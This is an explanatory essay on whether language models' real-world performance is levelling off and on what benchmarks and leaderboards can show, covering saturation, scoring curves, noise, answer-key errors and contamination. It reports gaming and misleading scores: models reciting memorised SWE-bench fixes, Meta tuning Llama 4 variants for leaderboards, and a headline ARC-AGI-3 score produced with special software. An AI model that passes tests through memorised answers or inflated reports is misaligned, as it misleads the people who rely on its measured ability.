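# Is the real-world performance of language models levelling off, and what can leaderboards show?

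## What a plateau is, and why one is hard to see

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few rivals build them and release new versions every few months. Many now also work as agents, using tools such as a browser or a command line to complete tasks that take many steps.

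Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how good a model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with an answer key, or a collection of software bugs with tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by one or more scores, with rules on who can enter and what the public can see.

Several times since 2023, commentators have declared that the models in these rankings have more or less stopped improving, usually calling this a "plateau". A plateau here means a lasting fall, to near zero, in the rate at which successive frontier models improve at a stated kind of work. One disappointing release doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a year in which progress runs at half its former speed. Anyone who claims a plateau also has to name the kind of work, since models could stop improving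 at business letters while they continue to improve at mathematics.

### Three claims that share a name

People who claim a plateau sometimes mean that the models themselves have stopped improving. The subheading of *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), a New Yorker essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, called OpenAI's GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress "has stalled".

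People also say "plateau" when they mean that models are improving at things most users do not need. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the models had "already saturated the chat use case". Brian Basgen of Emerson College quoted him in EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) while asking whether language models might be a "plateau technology". Altman's remark supports a narrower claim: a newer model adds little for someone who wants a recipe or a polite refusal, because the older model already wrote a good one, however well the newer one handles a proof or a large codebase. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, told Newport, in a blog post also called *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, that he did not hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, although the newer ones scored better. That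 could be true even if capability were rising quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards this view that they might not have understood it. Their thesis is that capability takes a long time to have practical effects, which does not require capability to stall.

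Another claim is that models are still improving but the benchmark can no longer measure it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem formally. It compares the five best models on a benchmark, with scores from s₁ down to s₅. Each score is uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions, and on a test of n questions the standard error of a score s is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). (The paper replaces n with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate its comparison.) If the gap between s₁ and s₅ is smaller than about two standard errors of the difference, the test cannot tell the five models apart. A benchmark is saturated when the test cannot tell them apart and the top scores are also near its ceiling. If the top models cluster at similar scores some way below the ceiling, the benchmark shows stagnation.

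Stagnation looks more like a true plateau than saturation does, and it may be one. Akhtar and colleagues list the limits of current models among its causes, along with noise in the evaluation, a test too insensitive to pick up differences, and flawed questions. In practice it is hard to tell stagnation from saturation, because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. The study's saturation index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Both terms describe how models compare at one date, so five companies' models could tie every year while all getting much better from one year to the next.

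### Why steady progress can look flat

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how benchmarks wear out. Improving models use up the easy questions first, and as the test ages fewer and fewer items still separate one strong model from another. The effect on the score is a matter of arithmetic. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the link between ability and score as an S-shaped curve:

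score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets the curve's steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When α is 1, C − D is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each additional unit of C − D then multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

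Suppose ability rises by one such unit every year, and the best model starts two units below the test's difficulty.

| Year | C − D | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

A plot of the third column would level off, even though the second column climbs at the same pace throughout. The error rate gives a fairer picture of the last year, when it fell from about 5% to about 2%.

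Sampling noise makes gains near the top of the scale even harder to see. On a test of 200 questions, a rise from 50% to 73% is nearly five standard errors, which is easy to detect. A rise from 95% to 98% reflects the same gain in ability but is only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for calling a difference real.

A test that is too hard also hides progress. Extending the table back two years gives scores of 2% and 5%. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) attributes some of his bad forecasts to misreading the bottom of the curve. He had not fully appreciated that a move from 2% to 4% is the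 same size of jump as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like a move from 10% to 12%.

Real scores bend in this way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores on 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best fit is an S-curve that levels off at 94%. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the curve levels off at 92%. Ceilings below 100% are expected because benchmarks contain faulty questions. A lower ceiling also makes scores flatten earlier. With a ceiling of 94%, the last three scores in the table would be 83%, 90% and 92%. The exact ceilings may not be reliable, though, because the fitted curve for HumanEval, a coding test, levels off at 104%, which is an impossible score.

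The S-curve is an assumption that Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. They also assume that a single number captures what a model can do, which they grant is false. One log-odds unit may not be worth as much to a user at the top of the scale as in the middle. So the table shows only that a flat score is compatible with steady progress, and a flat score is also compatible with a plateau. If ability had stopped improving in year 5, the score would have stayed at 95% instead of rising to 98%, and someone with only this test would hardly have noticed the difference.

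Scores can also rise while practical ability stays the same. The most commonly suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, a model might solve half of the problems it has never seen. Its successors are no better at unseen problems, but each has memorized the answers to a fifth more of the test than the one before. The scores still rise from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%.

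One real case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became a standard industry measure of how well agents program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned it eighteen months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so higher scores increasingly reflected what a model had already seen. The score could therefore no longer show whether coding ability was still improving. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, and OpenAI then audited that test as well.

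### Level and slope

People often confuse how good models are (the level) with how fast they are improving (the slope), so one figure can be used to support both sides of an argument. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), agents still fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, which can sound like stalled progress. Yet accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. That is a rise of about 2.7 in the units of the table above.

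Measuring the level of performance takes one model, a fair sample of work and a standard to compare the results against, such as what an employer would accept. Measuring the slope, or how performance changes over time, takes several models from different dates. They have to attempt the same tasks with comparable tools and budgets, under the same graders, and the test must leave room for scores to rise or fall. Much of the evidence people offer for a plateau is about the level. A list of the newest model's silly mistakes, however long, doesn't show whether its predecessor made twice as many. A low level therefore doesn't prove a plateau. Models could also plateau at a high level, by reaching a professional standard at some job and then staying there for years.

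Convergence between companies can also be mistaken for a plateau, even while the top rating is rising. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026, the four leading companies' best models were within 25 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. A year earlier, the top four spanned about 97 points. But the highest rating had risen from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503.

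### The plateau claim since 2023

The claim that language models have levelled off is nearly as old as the chatbots built on them. In 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that scalable AI had "reached a plateau", a remark that Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* cited two years later.

The idea that progress was levelling off became headline news in November 2024, with a run of reports that AI had hit a "scaling wall". Until then companies had improved their models largely through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Each generation was bigger and used more text and computing power. People in the industry told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, that this approach was producing smaller gains. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4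 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had found its Claude 3.5 Opus better than the older version, but not by as much as its size and cost warranted. In the same week Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

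Sutskever had described a plateau in the returns from one ingredient, but some readers took this as a verdict on the whole field. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw mounting evidence that explosive growth might be ending. A substitute for that ingredient was already available in OpenAI's o1 model, which spent extra computing power on working through a problem before it answered. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown, who worked on o1, as saying that in earlier work on poker, giving a program 20 seconds to work through each hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

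Doubts persisted into 2025. In *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, Dean Valentine, co-founder of a security start-up, complained that models had not improved much at new tasks since August 2024. The doubts peaked when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Newport found it marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. An Edinburgh academic suggested in The Conversation's *GPT-5* (2025) that the release might mark the end of ever more complicated models.

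Part of the disappointment came from how OpenAI delivered GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, explained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, because the service switched between models behind the scenes. Another part came from what people compared it with, since stronger models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, observes that most releases since GPT-4 had been incremental updates. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o3 (released in April 2025) 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. GPT-5 was therefore far ahead of GPT-4 but only slightly ahead of o3, which was four months older. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 a year, or about 0.17 over that interval, so GPT-5's gain of 0.14 over o3 was close to the trend.

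Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came to a similar view within two weeks of the release. He relied on a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. These estimates suggested that progress had sped up somewhat, though he thought a one-time jump with o3 could also explain them. He had expected more progress, and he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. But he also took the year's results as evidence against the idea that models had reached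 the top of the S-curve shortly after GPT-4.

Eight months later he reversed the cut. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and with some help from surrounding software they were completing programming projects that would take a person months. The gains were greatest where a model could easily check its own work and try again, while "taste" and "judgment" were improving substantially more slowly. Someone whose job consists mostly of judgment could have accurately reported little change over the same months.

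Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had to revise her forecast faster. In mid-January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at around 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The 12-hour measurement was a poor one, since METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated by then and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was persuaded partly by the fact that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Her follow-up in August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), scored ten other predictions and found milestones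 arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her expectations, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding.

The widest check on such forecasts is Todd's, from October 2026, which covers 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, by a little. Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions, and models had reached 94% by September. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the same date, and models scored 53% a year before then.

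Those two tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models are probably furthest ahead on such tasks. Beating a forecast made in 2025 also does not rule out a slowdown in the past few months. Revenue is harder to dismiss as an artefact of testing. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no big effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

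## Fixed tests, whose scores can flatten or rise when ability does not

FrontierMath, on which Todd's forecast fell so far short, is a fixed test. Every model gets the same tasks, but changes in the best score don't always reflect changes in the models. Scores can flatten while models improve if the test has too few questions or its answer key contains errors, and contamination can raise scores even when the models have not improved.

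### How many tests still separate the best models

After defining saturation, Akhtar and colleagues tried to count how often it occurs. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added a few to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each test, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers are public.

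The study's saturation index takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, which gives an index of 0.22.

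By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests show high saturation, and 14 of those have an index above 0.9. The count includes some tests whose scores have merely stalled, because the formula does not independently estimate the highest achievable score. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions to keep them out of training data, has an index of 0.99, though its top models score only about 79%.

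The "nearly half" count also depends on how much noise one assumes, far more than the ranking of the tests does. The study uses the square root of each test's size, so the 500 questions of MATH-500 count as about 22. If they counted as 500, the same five scores would give an index of 0.14, which is "low" on the study's scale. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full sizes for all 60 tests, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of the study's five bands.

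Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that used all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation, but a close fit is easy to get with so many predictors and only 60 tests. Part of the size effect is also built into the index, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.

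The study found that tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, perhaps because experts write harder questions. Some, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after years of use. The study also found that tests with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone offers no lasting protection. But only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 50% to 25%, there would be about a one in four chance of finding at least two of the four saturated, the number expected of public tests. And even a test that never leaks will saturate if models become good at the task, so the finding is no argument against keeping answers secret to stop leaks from inflating scores.

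A correlational study of this size can establish that tied leaders are common on both new and old tests, but not why. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimisation against a fixed target push the scores closer together, though they grant that their analysis does not identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. Following the same tests over several years would help to separate the two explanations, but this study examined them at only one point in time.

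### What 198 questions can resolve

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. (The study's sample data mistakenly list 564.) *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports scores of 92.6% to 96.0% on the test for six recent models. All six are above the 92% at which the curve fitted in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* levelled off.

It is tempting to read an order of merit into such a list. Take two models that score 92% and 94%, and treat the scores as independent samples:

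- standard error at 92%: √(0.92 × 0.08 / 198) = 1.9 points
- standard error at 94%: √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198) = 1.7 points
- standard error of the difference: √(1.9² + 1.7²) = 2.6 points

The two-point gap is about 0.8 standard errors. The test would need about 1,250 questions for a gap of that size to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Even the 3.4-point gap between the top and bottom of OpenAI's list is only about 1.5 standard errors. Luck also inflates those scores somewhat, because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting.

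Running the same model again shows this noise. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes trials of an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and amounts of randomness. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

The calculation above is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the two models as if each had sat a different exam, when in fact they answered the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, reveals nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If the newer model alone solves b questions and the older model alone solves c, then

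difference = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c) / n

Scores of 92% and 94% are about 182 and 186 right answers, so the newer model has four more (b − c = 4). If exactly one model is right on 16 of the questions, the newer one on 10 and the older one on 6, the standard error drops from 2.6 points to 2.0. In the most favourable case, the newer model solves everything the older one did plus four more questions. The standard error is then 1.0 point, and the gap appears to be two standard errors.

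With only four disagreements, that approximation breaks down, and it is safer to count the possible outcomes. If two models are equally good, all four disagreements will favor the same model one time in eight. When every disagreement favors the same model, it takes six to get below the conventional 5% threshold. So even if a new model solves every question its predecessor solved, it has to gain at least three points on GPQA Diamond before this test can show that it is better. A model that scores 94% has only 12 questions left to gain, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

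### Wrong answers in the key

If a share e of the answers in a test's key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 1 − e, because it will rarely match the key's wrong answers. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that scores 88% has about two points left to gain, not twelve, so its successors will seem to stall however good they are.

Estimates of how common such errors are vary widely. Stanford HAI reports rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The 42% probably covers only the 50 most suspicious questions, because the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which would normally mean the share of those questions that reviewers confirmed as invalid. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about the same researchers' work, puts the rate as high as one in twenty.

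FrontierMath had far worse errors. Its problems are original, most would take a specialist hours, and a program checks the answers. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and dropped five, so only 172 of the original 300 (57%) had been sound.

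That number casts doubt on an earlier finding. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined how many problems models could solve if given many attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5, so the score seemed to be approaching a limit. Epoch found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all models and runs.

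So the share of problems that models had ever solved by October 2025 was the same as the share later found to be sound. The two sets may not be identical, because a model can sometimes give the answer a faulty key expects. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI were presumably impossible for anyone to solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, which may have been close to the highest score the old key allowed.

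Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that correcting the answer key raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. This is a problem for anyone looking for a plateau, because a test can rank models well even when its trend over time is badly distorted.

### How long a hard test lasts

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led the corrected FrontierMath in June with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. By September the best score was 94%, according to Todd's figures. On Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Eleven months earlier, GPT-5 had solved 29% of the easier tiers in one attempt. The corrected answer key explains some of that rise, but in under a year models still went from failing most of these problems, which take specialists hours or days each, to solving nearly all of them.

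The benchmark's makers had expected it to last longer. When the record was 50%, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, they thought it would saturate "in the next year or two", according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Rapid gains are not limited to mathematics. Stanford HAI found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a year.

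Replacing such tests is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for a test, which Epoch considers obsolete. It used text-only tasks that a computer could grade and that a human expert could do within hours and better than the models. A new test has to give up at least one of those properties, which takes more time and money. Longer tasks cost more to run, reports and designs need human graders, and if no expert is better than the models, the builders have to look for tasks that nobody can yet do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of this last kind, with 68 mathematical problems that were all open in August 2026. There is no answer key for a model to memorise, but someone has to choose the problems and state each one in a formal language so that a computer can check a proof.

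Some useful tests can still be built quickly. At a team outing, Epoch AI's staff made a small visual test by laying out the parts of an IKEA kit and asking models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40%. Epoch thinks one person enjoying themselves for a week can build a useful test of this kind. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of Epoch's benchmark builders, argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can speed up the building of tests. For example, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath caught errors that the expert mathematicians who vetted the problems had missed. New tests will keep coming, but for text-based reasoning in particular, flat scores on the well-known public tests are more likely now than in 2023 to mean that test builders have fallen behind.

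### SWE-bench Verified, where both errors occurred at once

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a change that must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500, and an undated review by Epoch AI described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

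In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. (Stanford HAI's figure of "close to 100%" for 2025 appears to be a percentage of a human baseline.) To find out whether the slowdown was due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

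Most of the faults were in the hidden tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the bug report. For example, one problem is to add support for Python's type hints, and its tests fail any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One report describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

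That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If an honest solver fails all of them, the highest score it can get is about 84%, and a record of 80.9% is already close to that. The faulty problems therefore caused much of the apparent plateau.

But some models were passing the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. If all 31 solutions came from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of the model's score, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. That is an upper limit, because some may have been lucky guesses and earlier models may have benefited in the same way.

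To see how widespread such memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. The memorised fixes it found contributed to OpenAI's decision to abandon the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited both a fix and the problem text when given only the problem's identification number. These results show that the models had memorised fixes, but not how many points this adds to their scores, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it while working.

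*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises two earlier audits with similar findings. One found that in about a third of successful fixes, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments, so the model could copy it. In the other, models asked to name the file that needed changing were correct up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time on files from outside it. The second figure is a warning, because it shows how much a model can guess without having memorised anything.

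Even a legitimate pass on this benchmark is limited evidence of real-world ability. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass.

When OpenAI tested models the same way on the suggested successor, SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could produce a complete fix from memory. But the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that some ways of running the test let agents look up the real fix, and that its own repairs may not prevent this in every case.

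### How much remembered answers add

Contamination raises scores, but this alone does not create false progress. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and has a true ability a on the rest. Then

score = m + (1 − m)a

If contamination gives every model the answers to 14% of the questions, a true rise from 50% to 60% appears as a rise from 57% to 65.6%. Steady contamination therefore makes scores too high but slightly understates progress. Contamination creates a false rise only if it grows from one model to the next. That may well happen on a popular public test, because copies and discussions of the questions accumulate online. But anyone who attributes a rising curve to contamination has to show both that questions leaked and that the contamination grew.

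Direct estimates of the effect are modest. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions online and judged 13.8% of them contaminated, which he estimated raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject. He also hid parts of the questions and asked six models to fill them in, and found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions. The two results differ by a factor of five on the same questions, so neither method can be very precise. The second can overcount because a model may fill in a missing option from its knowledge of the subject, and the first can undercount because a model may have learned a question from a text that the search missed. The models he tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were also well behind the best models by then.

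A better check is to give models new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have read about those flaws. OpenAI then built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

Taken alone, Astra's drop of 61 points makes it easy to conclude that the progress was an illusion. The scores of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest otherwise:

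| Model | Original ExploitBench | New flaws, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Scores fall sharply on the new flaws, but the gain between the models grows from 21.5 points to 33.5. The old test overstated how well either model could exploit an unfamiliar flaw, but it correctly showed which model was better. Some of the drop may not be due to memorization, since recent flaws in well-maintained software could be harder to exploit. This is one company's comparison of two of its own models, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

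### Where models hold up on fresh questions

Other checks found much smaller effects, or none. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should do worse on the problems held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI has solutions to and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has solutions to and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The check is weak, because with 53 problems held back in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap there would have needed to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. But it does not support the idea that access to the solutions drove the record.

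Competitions set new questions every year. According to Stanford HAI, a Google system scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, enough for silver, and Gemini Deep Think scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold. Neither system could have trained on the problems beforehand, so recall of the answers can't explain the scores. The seven-point difference is a rough measure of the gain, because the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

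*FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether models can design efficient algorithms for large planning problems, using 180 tasks drawn from published papers. The researchers gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the problem and the method. Among eleven models other than Claude Fable 5, eight each seemed to know at most 17 of the papers, and the highest count was 30. The researchers then removed every task whose paper any model seemed to know, which left 74. Some models in the middle of the table swapped places, but the leaders stayed the same.

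For programming, *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' solutions to its code-restructuring tasks with the changes human programmers had made. The tasks come from public projects, so the human versions could be in the training data. On its two measures of similarity, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored no higher than 0.16, far below what copying would produce. This rules out recital, but it would not catch a model that remembered the idea of a fix and wrote its own code. *SWE Atlas* itself says that the result does not prove the test clean. Developers have also begun some screening for memorised problems. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it looked for such problems in three versions of SWE-bench and left them out of its headline scores.

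Together, these checks make it hard to argue that recent gains come mostly from memorisation. The evidence is strongest for mathematics, where it is easy to tell that a problem is new. The evidence for software is more mixed, and a score on an old public software test may well be several points too high.

### Training for the test, and better software around the model

Even if no answers leak, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on many tasks that resemble the test. Stanford HAI reports that Meta faced criticism in 2025 for tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, and perhaps for training on test data, which the company disputed. In other cases, it is hard to tell whether training has improved the skill being tested. Practising on thousands of bug reports may teach a model to fix bugs, or it may teach it the conventions of a dozen Python projects.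 Telling which has happened requires a test of the same skill in a different form, because knowing those conventions would also help with new questions from the same source.

The choice of prompt used to matter a great deal, but it now matters little on simple question-and-answer tests. For agents, what matters much more is the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and controls what it remembers between steps. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. That is about twice the six-month gain that led OpenAI to audit the test. But when Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds across several benchmarks, they found that some specialised ones had large advantages over general ones, while others had none.

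The most dramatic case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and that run cost less, $19,000 against $26,000. With the standard software, Astra also scored lower on low effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning at all (35.2%).

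OpenAI's table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and its note about special software referred only to Astra. The 70-point gap therefore partly reflected a difference in software as well as in the models. Astra's 62.7% under the standard conditions was still a record, so the progress was real but smaller than the table suggested.

Published scores can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures in the announcement after it went online. A rival's score on FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78%, a difference of four answers on 41 problems.

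Whether gains from better software count as false progress depends on the question. To find out whether the underlying models are still improving, a comparison has to hold the software constant. But a company that buys an agent gets the software along with the model, so for that company the gain is real. Holding the software constant can also create a false plateau if newer models need tools or memory that the old software does not provide. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have scored 37 points lower with the standard software.

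## Leaderboards based on users' votes

Even a well-made fixed test eventually runs short of questions that separate the best models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets new questions from its users every day. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. By June 2026 users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and AI companies routinely cited its rankings when they launched a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The rankings are good evidence of which answers people prefer, but much weaker evidence of whether models have stopped improving, because the ratings measure each model only against other models.

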